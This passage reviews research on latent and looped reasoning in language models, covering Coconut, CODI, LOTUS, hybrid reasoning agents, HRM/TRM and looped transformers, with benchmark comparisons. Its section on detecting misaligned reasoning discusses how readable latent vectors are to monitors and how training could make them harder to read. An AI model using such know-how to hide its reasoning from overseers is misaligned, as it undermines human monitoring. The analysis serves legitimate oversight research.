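On the first two rows, the best latent method kept almost nine-tenths of the accuracy of written reasoning, but on the last row it kept only about two-fifths. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did even worse on MATH, scoring under 15% with latent reasoning and about 53% with written reasoning. The comparison is fair because both methods started from the same model and the same problems. However, the models were small and trained without reinforcement learning, so the results can't rule out that latent methods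 would catch up with more training. The trend is still discouraging for anyone hoping to replace the written reasoning of a frontier model, which may run to many thousands of tokens.

To find the cause, Yerram and colleagues gave C-MTP the correct reasoning, compressed into its usual vectors, and had it write only the answer. On the full-sentence version of the task, it then reached 88–95% of the accuracy of written reasoning given the same help, so compression itself loses little. Accuracy drops when the model generates its own vectors, because a wrong digit or sign in one carries into the next and the errors build up. The researchers argue that CODI fails instead because its small, fixed number of vectors is enough for short solutions but not for long ones.

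### Two claims to have closed the gap

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Thought Flow* that their method beats both written reasoning and earlier latent methods. It draws each vector at random from a learned distribution and trains the model to sample chains of vectors with probability proportional to a reward. The reward is the quality of the answer multiplied by exp(−0.03 × T), where T is the number of vectors, so the reward for a chain of ten vectors is about a quarter lower than for an equally good answer with none. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.1% on GSM8k problems using 3.4 vectors on average, compared with 50.1% for ReGuLaR, the best earlier latent method, and 19.2% for written reasoning.

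That last figure is far too low to be a serious baseline. The researchers trained the latent methods on the task but only prompted the model to reason in text. When Yerram and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model an eighth of the size on problems from the same collection, it scored 61.9% with written reasoning. The written answers in *Latent Thought Flow* also average roughly 120 tokens on every dataset and with every model, which may mean a length limit cut them off. The paper is decent evidence that one latent method improves on others, but it provides no evidence that latent reasoning beats written reasoning.

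Fan and colleagues make a much better case. Their method, LOTUS, puts 150 placeholder positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, one block for each solution step. The model processes all 150 positions together and repeats this six times, which makes it a kind of looped transformer. During training, each position has to predict the token in the corresponding place in a written solution. At test time, the model writes only the answer.

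With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8k, against 71.5% for the same model fine-tuned to reason in text. LOTUS averaged 63.9% on three other arithmetic tests, against 62.1% for the text-reasoning model. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times as fast. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of equations, the two methods tied at about 68%, and LOTUS's thinking phase was 6.9 times as fast.

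LOTUS closes the gap on short problems, against a properly trained baseline. It is also faster, even though its six passes over 150 positions come to 900 token-sized computations and written reasoning in equations needs only about 27. The speed-up comes from processing many positions at once on a graphics chip, and Fan and colleagues measured it on one question at a time, when most of the chip would otherwise be idle. A company serving thousands of users fills that idle capacity with other people's questions, so it might save nothing or even pay more. The method also depends on knowing roughly how long the solutions are. Six blocks are enough because 99% of GSM8k solutions have at most six steps, and running a seventh pass at test time lowered the score slightly, to 69.3%. There is no sign yet that LOTUS can think for longer about a harder problem, which is the main advantage of written reasoning.

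### Hybrid Reasoning Agents

The strongest result so far came in October 2026 from researchers at Stanford, Together AI, the University of Illinois and Meta. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, let a model alternate between text and vectors as it works. The model writes a marker to enter latent mode, thinks in vectors for as long as it chooses, and returns to text to search the web, run code or answer. A small added network, HybridLink, adjusts each output vector h before the model reads it back in:

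next input = h + W₂ · σ(W₁ · h),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple non-linear function. The model leaves latent mode when the adjusted vector comes closer to the exit marker than to any other token.

The researchers applied this to Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For comparison they trained text-only agents from the same base models with the same budget, including reinforcement learning. That makes the written-reasoning baseline the strongest in any of these four studies. For the 14-billion-parameter models the scores were:

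| Benchmark | Hybrid agent | Best text-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 45.8% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 88.2% | 87.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| WebWalker (finding information on websites) | 49.5% | 40.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 16.0% | 10.0% |

The hybrid agents also needed 35–55% fewer tokens and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. In maths, their leads are smaller than the average margin of error that Zou, Qi and colleagues report, about 3.8 points either way, so the fair reading is equal accuracy with fewer tokens and less time. The leads on the last two benchmarks are well outside the margin. Some of the advantage on web tasks may come from a reward for using several tools. Without that reward, the 8-billion-parameter hybrid agent's score on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, fell from 43.7% to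 38.8%, the same as the best text-only agent's, but it stayed well ahead on WebWalker.

The paper also compares its agents with much larger commercial models, but these wins are weaker evidence for latent reasoning because they come mostly from training in web search. On WebWalker, the 14-billion-parameter agent scores 49.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores 11.0%, but an 8-billion-parameter agent that reasons only in text also beats Luna, with 30.0%.

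The bigger question for a frontier laboratory is how the method would compare with written reasoning after heavy training. Zou, Qi and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on about 13,000 problems, and the text-only agents wrote only around 2,000 tokens per problem. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model with far more training, scored much higher on an earlier year's AIME. Nobody has shown that a hybrid agent keeps its advantage over written reasoning as good as R1's.

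### Why these methods are hard to scale

Text is easy to train on because every token of a written solution exists before training starts. A model can process a 1,000-token solution in one pass, predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. In Coconut, the model must compute the first vector before it can compute the second. Training with n vectors therefore takes n + 1 passes, which must run in order, so adding chips doesn't help. Six vectors take seven passes, which is tolerable for a small experiment, but a thousand would take 1,001. Even at six vectors, Yerram and colleagues estimate that a training step with CODI takes about twice as long as one with C-MTP, which avoids the problem.

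C-MTP avoids it by building its vectors from the words of a written solution, so all of them are available at the start. LOTUS gives each of its positions a written token as a target. Zou, Qi and colleagues run the model once over the written solution to predict every vector at the same time, then a second time with those vectors as input. All of these methods gain speed by tying the vectors to words, which removes much of the freedom that made vectors attractive.

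Models also seem to need written reasoning to learn from before they can reason in vectors. When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages and trained Coconut on only questions and answers, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly worse than a model with no reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by contrast, learned to reason in text using only rewards for correct answers.

Coconut is also difficult to train with reinforcement learning. The standard algorithms compare each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the old one. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and the algorithm uses this ratio to control the size of the update. A Coconut vector has no such probability, because the model computes it directly instead of choosing it from a list of possible tokens.

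One solution is to make the vectors random. In *Latent Thought Flow*, the model draws each vector from a bell-shaped distribution, so each vector has a probability density. But when Zou, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model of this kind with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, the model averaged 47.5% over three datasets. It averaged 59.7% with their own training objective.

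Zou, Qi and colleagues instead calculate the ratio only for the text. They record the vectors from each attempt and feed the same ones back in when they update the model. This method produced the scores above. But the vectors follow mechanically from whatever came before them, so two attempts at a problem can differ only where the model writes text. Reinforcement learning of this kind learns from the differences between attempts, so it has less to learn from when the model does more of its reasoning in vectors.

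### Do the vectors do the reasoning?

Removing Coconut's vectors barely changes its score on ProsQA, though it should ruin the score if Coconut searches through several branches at once in those vectors. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained the main methods on GPT-2 and found that Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA with its vectors and 97.8% without them. CODI scored 80.0% both ways. The search-like pattern of probabilities did appear in Coconut, but it also appeared in a model with the same staged training and blank tokens in place of vectors. The puzzle about Alex therefore illustrates what researchers can read out of a vector, but it is little evidence of how the model finds its answer.

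On arithmetic, however, both models rely on their vectors. Without them, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k dropped from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. Oddly, a version of Coconut that Aswal and colleagues trained with its stages partly shuffled improved without its vectors, from 30.8% to 39.1%. They also caution against sorting vectors into used and unused, because greatly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's vectors could still change its answers on ProsQA, where the model could do without them.

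*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tests a three-layer model, trained with CODI, on a task with known intermediate results. Starting from the first number, each step multiplies by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate result is 22 and the answer is 39. Liang and Pan looked for the intermediate results in the model's six latent vectors. With two or three steps, they found these results, and the model depended on them. Accuracy fell to 3.8% when they cut off the answer from the whole latent section. With four or more steps, they could usually find only the last one or two results.

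They attribute this to a shortcut in the task. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so the model no longer needs most of what came before. If the divisor is a prime number, no multiplier except zero erases anything. The model then has to keep track of the whole history, and its accuracy fell and the intermediate results largely disappeared from the vectors. We can't infer from a model this small what a large one would do, but the result is a reason not to assume that six vectors contain six steps of reasoning.

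The hybrid agents depend much more clearly on their vectors. When Zou, Qi and colleagues swapped in vectors from a different problem, the 14-billion-parameter agent's score on MATH-500 fell from 88.2% to 48.6%. Replacing each vector with that of the nearest ordinary word lowered the score only to 87.2%. On this evidence, the agent makes hardly any use of a vector's capacity to hold more information than a single token. Its savings seem to come mainly from taking fewer steps. A text-only agent trained to be equally brief might save nearly as much, but the paper's main comparisons don't include one.

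### Detecting misaligned reasoning in vectors

The same finding is good for monitoring, at least for this design, because if ordinary words can replace the vectors, a developer can print and read those words. LOTUS is also fairly readable. Fan and colleagues could recover the correct token of the written solution from 71% of the positions that should hold one, and the correct token was among the top five candidates at 86% of those positions.

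Aswal and colleagues warn that readable vectors can create "false interpretability", because the intermediate results they contain may have no effect on the model's answer. The word-replacement test partly addresses this by showing that the readable content is enough to produce the right answer. It doesn't show that the rest is always harmless. A maths problem gives the model no incentive to hide anything, and the one-point drop in accuracy suggests that the words leave something out.

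Zou, Qi and colleagues also tested monitoring, but only whether a monitor could predict if the agent's final answer was correct. The monitor saw the problem and the agent's text, without its latent steps. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.989 for the 14-billion-parameter hybrid agent and 0.990 for the text-only one. A monitor that strong can solve most of the problems itself, so it hardly needs the agent's reasoning. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, also did no worse with the hybrid agent. But an agent that makes a mistake is very different from one that sabotages its task and hides it. None of these studies trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and then checked whether anyone could find that goal in its vectors, so we don't know how well monitors would detect misaligned reasoning there.

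Training could also make the vectors harder to read. During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter hybrid agent moved a growing share of its work from text into vectors, although the reward had no term for this. The researchers kept HybridLink fixed throughout, which may have helped the vectors stay close to words. If a developer let HybridLink change during training to improve performance, the vectors might become less readable.

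These experiments involve little hidden reasoning by the standards discussed earlier. Seven passes through GPT-2's 12 layers make 84 layers in sequence, fewer than some large ordinary models have in a single pass. In the monitoring test, the 14-billion-parameter hybrid agent took an average of 183 latent steps per problem. Even if all these steps were consecutive, its 40 layers would perform about 29,000 heavy serial operations by Roger's method of counting, well under his threshold of 100,000. The same design would easily pass that threshold at the reasoning lengths of a frontier model.

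Apart from any gain in accuracy, reasoning in vectors could help laboratories keep their models' reasoning from rivals. Zou, Qi and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered hidden written reasoning from encrypted traces. They point out that a hybrid agent's latent steps leave no text to steal, while the company that owns HybridLink can still read them. Outside researchers and auditors would then have to rely on the company to see any of the model's reasoning.

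## The Hierarchical and Tiny Recursive models: a striking result on narrow puzzles

Coconut gave laboratories no performance reason to abandon written reasoning, but in 2025 two small teams reported results that seemed to give them one, on puzzles that leading reasoning models failed to solve. Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore, published its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June. It has 27 million parameters, about a fifth as many as GPT-2. In October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters. Both models reason entirely in internal numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call written reasoning "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution" in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*.

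### How the models refine an answer

Both models take in a whole puzzle as a grid and fill in every cell of the answer at once. HRM contains two small transformers of four layers each, a fast one (L) and a slow one (H). Each keeps an internal state:

- fast step: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)
- slow step: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the encoded puzzle. In one pass, HRM takes two fast steps and one slow step, repeats all three, and then uses an output layer to turn z_H into a proposed answer. The model can make up to 16 passes, each starting from the states the previous one produced. Sixteen passes come to 384 layers in sequence, or about 1,500 heavy serial operations by Roger's counting method, far below his threshold.

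During training, the software compares the proposed answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the parameters each time, a technique called deep supervision. To save memory, it traces errors back through only the last two of the six steps in a pass, and not into earlier passes.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) rejects Sapient's explanation of the design, which is based on brain regions working at different speeds. She argues that z_H is just the current answer and z_L a set of working notes. TRM therefore uses one two-layer network for both jobs. It updates the notes six times, revises the answer once, and does this three times per pass. On Sudoku, a single network scored 87.4% and two separate ones 82.4%. Tracing errors through a full round of seven steps brought a much larger gain, as TRM scored only 56.5% with HRM's shortcut.

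The output layer can turn the current answer into a readable grid at any stage, so researchers can watch the models revise it, but the notes can't be made readable in this way.

### The training data and the scores

Both teams trained a separate model for each kind of puzzle and didn't train on ordinary text. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles, which require an average of 22 guesses each from a good conventional solver. Maze-Hard has 1,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, and the model must find the shortest route, which is always longer than 110 steps.

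ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each task gives two or three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Sapient trained HRM on 960 tasks. These included the 400 tasks used in its evaluation, with their worked examples but not their test answers. Sapient made up to 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. At test time the model solved the variants too, and its two most common answers were submitted as the two attempts allowed. Jolicoeur-Martineau used a similar procedure. Her ARC runs took about three days on four H100 chips, which would cost less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour.

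| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| Transformer of HRM's size, one pass | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
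| Grok 4 | not given | not given | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The ARC scores are for public tasks. Even on these, xAI's general-purpose model Grok 4 scored well above both small models. The zeros for R1 and o3-mini on Sudoku and mazes are less damning than they look, because nobody had trained those models specifically for the puzzles. A model that can write and run code can also use a conventional Sudoku solver instead of searching for the solution itself.

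HRM scored 55% on Sudoku when trained on 1,000 puzzles. Its abstract mentions "nearly perfect performance" alongside the figure of 1,000 training samples, but that result came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

### What the ARC Prize team found

Posts on X about HRM drew more than 4 million views. In August 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published an independent test of the model, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On tasks that ARC Prize keeps offline, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for such a small model. The drop from about 40% on public tasks was at the high end of normal variation. A model that had only overfitted the public tasks might have scored 10% or less.

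The team then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes:

- **The hierarchy.** An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, placed in the same training process, came within about five points of HRM. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of that gap.
- **Repeated passes.** Allowing a second pass added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
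- **Training on the evaluation tasks.** When the team trained HRM only on the worked examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%, against 41% with the full training set.
- **Variants of each task.** These helped a great deal in training, but 300 per task did almost as well as 1,000.

The ablations count against the two-speed hierarchy that Sapient had advertised, but not against latent recurrence in general, because the replacement transformer also ran in repeated passes. Much of the benefit of those passes came during training, though. A model trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. This means HRM did not need much hidden reasoning at test time on ARC.

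When it answers, HRM also receives only the test grid and an identification code for the puzzle, without the task's worked examples. It has to learn which rule belongs to which code during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it has not trained on.

TRM has the same weakness. ARC Prize reproduced its result, scoring 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined the reproduced model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. Its 40% score fell to zero with the wrong puzzle codes, and to 29.25% without voting over 1,000 variants. The model had already reached 38.25% after the first of its four recursion steps, so the later steps added only about two points.

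Recurrence does much more on puzzles that need a long search. Cutting the depth of each TRM pass from 42 layers to 12 lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 73.7%. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five architectures on grid puzzles and finds that the recurrent ones, with or without a hierarchy, came steadily closer to the solution over 16 steps, while the non-recurrent ones stayed more than 30 cells away. Wang, Li and colleagues themselves found that extra passes at test time helped on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC, where most solutions take only a few transformations. ARC is therefore a poor demonstration of latent reasoning, even though it made these models famous.

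### Why the results put little pressure on frontier laboratories

There appears to be no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind changed course because of HRM or TRM, though they may have tested the designs privately. Outside those laboratories, TRM won first place for papers in the 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and other small teams adapted it. Fortune (2025) reported that Sapient's founders believed HRM could surpass transformers entirely, but a laboratory had several reasons to doubt this.

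The tasks were narrow, and a design that worked on one could fail on another. Without attention, TRM got its best Sudoku score but scored zero on mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that both models give a single fixed answer to each question. Neither could hold a conversation or write code, so a laboratory could not have put either into a product.

That explains why nobody replaced a language model with HRM, but a laboratory could still have borrowed the idea of repeated passes. The ablations matter more to that choice. They showed within about two months that the advertised hierarchy contributed little and that much of the ARC score came from training on the evaluation tasks' own examples. A small developer's headline score should therefore influence a well-resourced laboratory much less than a gain that remains after everything else contributing to the score is removed.

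The laboratories also had another way to improve on ARC. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The recurrence in OpenAI's recent models does not account for most of this progress, since GPT-5.6 had already scored 97.5% and 92.5% in July, before GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to work out the rules and goals of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it.

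Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests.

The laboratories would probably have ignored HRM and TRM even if they had no interest in readable reasoning. As with Coconut, we can therefore infer little about their restraint from their inaction.

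### From puzzles to language

Sapient tried to answer the objection about narrowness in May 2026. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch in 46 hours for about $1,500. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These scores are competitive with those of open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that used an estimated 96 to 432 times as much training compute.

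HRM-Text is a kind of looped transformer that produces ordinary tokens. For each token, it runs three fast steps and one slow step, then repeats the sequence once. Each step has 16 layers, so each token passes through 128, which is not extreme by the standards of large models. But Sapient also removed the long reasoning traces from the training data so that the model would rely on internal computation instead. The model can still write out shorter worked solutions.

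HRM-Text differed from an ordinary language model in its training as well as its architecture. Most models learn to predict every token of a text. Sapient trained this one only on questions with responses, and only to predict the response. It also let every token of the question draw on every other, including later ones. Unlike with the first HRM, the team published its own ablation, with equal training compute in every row:

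| 1-billion-parameter model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, usual training | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Transformer, predicting only responses | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| The same, with two-way attention in the question | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| HRM, with both training changes | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

Switching to the HRM architecture as the last step added 7 to 10 points. Its share of the gain depends on the order of the changes. With the usual training, the switch added 17.8 points on GSM8K but only 3.1 on MMLU. In either order, the training changes accounted for at least half of the total gain on all three tests. A laboratory could adopt those changes without hiding any reasoning.

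The rest is still a real gain in a compute-matched comparison. HRM also beat larger transformers trained with about as much compute. On DROP, a reading test, it scored 82.2%, against 77.0% for a deep transformer with 3 billion parameters and 76.2% for a simple looped transformer. TRM's single shared network, which had been better on Sudoku, was unstable when trained on language at 1 billion parameters.

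Comparisons with other developers' models are less reliable because HRM-Text's training data resembled the tests. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) found that multiple-choice tasks dominated the training data. When Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested HRM-Text themselves, it scored 0% on HumanEval, a programming test.

This Danish team trained a 1.78-billion-parameter model of the same design on broader data, and the latest version scored 73.2% on HumanEval and 91.7% on GSM8K. The result shows that the design can support a more general model, but the team's benchmark tables cannot isolate the effect of the architecture because they compare the model with other developers' models, which had different training data. The team also could not freely adjust the finished model's depth. Changing the number of fast steps reduced its quality somewhat, and changing the number of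 slow steps broke it. Another group has used Sapient's code and data to build *LoopVL* (2026), which adds images.

A more controlled test again found little value in the hierarchy. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens. They gave one model separate fast and slow states, as in HRM, and kept the parameters, loop count and training budget the same. Its score rose by more than a point on three of ten benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three others. On MATH-500 it fell from 29.2% to 22.0%. However, both states shared one network, whereas HRM-Text has two, and they were still testing a version with separate networks.

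## Huginn, Ouro, Loopie and Nanbeige: do looped models win at equal cost?

HRM-Text belongs to a larger family of looped language models, most of which have no hierarchy and run the same layers more than once. These models are closer to what frontier laboratories build than Coconut or the puzzle models are, because they write ordinary text and train on ordinary data. OpenAI reportedly took the approach of one of them, Huginn, for GPT-6 Astra. Their developers often report that they match ordinary models several times their size. Even if that is true, a laboratory could still have no reason to adopt the design, because a model that runs all its layers four times takes about four times as much compute to train and run as one that runs them once.

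### What happens in each pass

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, is a simple example of a looped model. Each token's vector passes through the model's 22 layers, then returns to layer 1 and passes through them all again before the model predicts the next token. Raschka explains that this gives 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22, but takes almost twice as much computation as a single pass.

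Le, Doan and colleagues review such designs in *Looped Transformers* (2026) and describe them with three steps:

- start: h₀ = P(x)
- each pass: hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)
- output: G(h₍R₎)

Here x is the input, F is the repeated block and R is the loop count. P and G can contain layers that run only once. Huginn has two such layers at the start, two at the end and a block of four between them, so 32 passes make 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. It also gives the block the original input on every pass, so later passes don't have to rely on earlier ones to preserve it.

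Looping saves memory on weights but can increase the memory needed for attention. In each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every token. The value holds information for later tokens, and the key helps determine how much of it they use. The software stores both in a KV cache to avoid computing them again. A looped layer receives a different vector on the second pass, so it produces a different key and value. Nanbeige therefore stores 44 sets per token instead of 22. Its developers tried sharing one set between the passes, which halved the cache, but they kept both sets because the model improved less with sharing. When Halloran ran the model on a computer with 32 GiB of memory, the second pass effectively doubled peak attention memory, and he had to process prompts in chunks to fit longer texts (*Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, 2026).

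Looped models are also harder to train. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the model's error, and a weight in the repeated block affects the error once per pass. Training adds these effects together, so the adjustment can become too large, and it changes every pass at once. The block also tends to push a token's vector in a similar direction on each pass, which can make the vector grow.

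Several methods are meant to prevent this. *SMELT*, discussed below, divides each of the block's updates by the loop count. DeepLoop rescales the model to allow for the accumulated adjustments. With seven passes on a model of GPT-2's size, it lowered the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 2.770 to 2.751, though in only one training run. Parcae is also meant to make looped training stable. Huginn's developers reduced the resources needed for training by tracing errors back through only the last eight passes, but the scaling experiments below show a drawback to this shortcut.

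### Four looped models

| Model | Parameters | Passes | Training data | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use | Trillion-token scale | HellaSwag (commonsense): 65.2% with 32 passes |
| Ouro (ByteDance, 2025) | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 | Trillion-token scale | Larger model: MMLU 82.7%, AIME 2024 62.5% |
| Loopie (IQuest Research, July 2026) | 20 billion, 2 billion active per token | 2 | 3.5 trillion tokens, then 2 trillion of worked examples | MMLU 81.3%, AIME 2024 92.1% |
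| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 3 billion, excluding the token vectors | 2 | 28 trillion tokens | Before fine-tuning: GSM8K 92.7%, GPQA 53.3% |

These are good scores for the models' sizes. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the larger Ouro with Google's Gemma-4 E4B, which has more parameters. Ouro scored about 10 points higher on MMLU and 13 points higher on AIME 2024. But Ouro runs its whole stack four times, so Gao and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. By the same reasoning, they would compare Huginn with a model of 112 billion. That seems too high, since only half of Huginn's layers repeat. Huginn executes 132 layers instead of 8, about 16 times as many, so a fair comparison would be closer to 58 billion.

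The training data makes the other two models difficult to judge. Nanbeige scored 92.7% on GSM8K, up from its predecessor's 85.9%, but it was also trained on more data, with a larger share of maths and code. Loopie's developers emphasise that it needed only 3.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, against 36 trillion for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an ordinary model with similar scores in maths. But Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had written or rewritten some of Loopie's training text, so Loopie benefited indirectly from their much longer training.

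*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the model's technical report, adds that two passes retain about 75% of the "token efficiency" of a standard transformer, but doesn't define the phrase. The comparison is presumably with an ordinary model that does as much work per token, since a second pass should help a model learn more from each token than the same 22 layers run once. On that reading, training Nanbeige on 28 trillion tokens was about as effective as training such a model on 21 trillion. The second pass made the model better for its size, but some of the computation would have helped more in separate layers.

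### The same model can win and lose

Researchers can compare a looped model with an ordinary one at equal parameters, at equal training computation or at equal serving cost. Serving cost depends on the computation for each token and the memory needed for the weights and the KV cache.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to measure the difference. Every model in their main experiment executed 20 layers per token. The ordinary ones had 20 separate layers. The looped ones had two layers at each end and, between them, a block of eight that ran twice, a block of four that ran four times or a block of two that ran eight times. The best fit for the results was

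effective parameters = N₁ + r^0.46 × N₂,

where N₁ is the number of parameters that the model uses once, N₂ the number in the repeated block and r the loop count. An exponent of 1 would mean that a repeated block was as good as separate ones, and 0 would mean that repetition was useless.

With four passes, r^0.46 is about 1.9, so the block takes as much computation to run as four separate blocks but improves prediction less than two would. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million. But it takes as much computation to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, which would predict text better. It also needs about as much computation per token in use as the 1-billion-parameter model. Its only advantage in serving is that its weights take up less memory.

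The loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher with two passes than without looping, and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. The gap didn't close when Schwethelm and colleagues trained a pair of models with about 20 times the largest budget in their main experiment, but it does depend on the design. Passing two parallel vectors between loops instead of one raised the exponent to 0.65, and some two-pass models then matched or beat the ordinary ones. Tracing errors back through only the later passes, as Huginn does, lowered the exponent to 0.38. That shortcut still improved the loss because it left more computation for training on additional text.

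Looped models may do better at reasoning than expected from their loss. Le and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues in which a 12-layer model run twice averaged 34.3% on maths word problems. An ordinary 24-layer model trained on the same data scored 29.3%, although it was better at predicting text. Other looped models did not consistently beat the ordinary one. Eight layers run three times scored 0.9 points lower, six run four times scored 0.5 points higher, and four run six times scored 4.5 points lower. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference in maths at smaller budgets.

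### Larger tests with mixtures of experts

Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can therefore add experts without adding much computation per token. This design suits looping because a layer can send a token to different experts on the second pass, so the model doesn't just repeat the same calculation.

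In a Meta paper, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, compared a looped model with an ordinary one more than twice its size. Both cost about the same to train. With the looped model making five passes, the results were:

| | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Computation per token in use | 1.8 | 1.0 |
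| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 31.8% | 29.8% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 27.0% | 39.8% |
| Average of 14 tests | 46.9% | 50.2% |

The looped model kept up in reasoning but fell far behind in recall, probably because it had fewer weights for storing facts. Serving it would also take 80% more computation per token. The looped model would be a sensible choice for a phone with little memory, but not for a data centre where computation is the main expense.

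*SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, finds that looped models have an advantage when they don't have fewer parameters than the ordinary models they are compared with. In one example, the researchers took a 12-layer model and ran its middle six layers twice, for 18 layers of computation. To offset the extra computation, they shortened the vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, then restored the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. They also adjusted the attention step to keep the KV cache about the same size. The looped and ordinary models then had nearly equal parameters, training computation and cache.

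Looping then reduced the training computation needed for a given loss by 6.8% to 18.0%. The advantage held in models with up to 54 billion parameters, was largest on code, and was greater on benchmarks than the loss would predict. This is the strongest evidence that looping helps for some reason other than extra computation. A laboratory spending a billion dollars on training would care about a saving of that size. But the saving comes from adding only 50% more layers through looping, so it gives the laboratory no reason to build a model with hundreds of loops.

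Loopie's results are harder to interpret because the comparison that Gao and colleagues call "compute-matched" matched the time per training step, not the amount of computation. They started from an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers, halved the number of layers and ran each twice before moving on to the next. This left the computation unchanged but halved the memory needed for intermediate results in training, so each chip could process twice as many sequences at a time and work more efficiently.

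They spent the time saved on a larger looped model, with 27 layers and longer vectors. By their estimate, this model does 1.42 times as much computation per token as the ordinary one, though each training step takes about as long. It started behind and overtook the ordinary model after roughly 600 billion of 800 billion tokens. Anyone who rents chips by the hour and has a similar training system would benefit, but a laboratory whose software already keeps its chips busy might gain much less. The model would also need the extra computation per token when in use.

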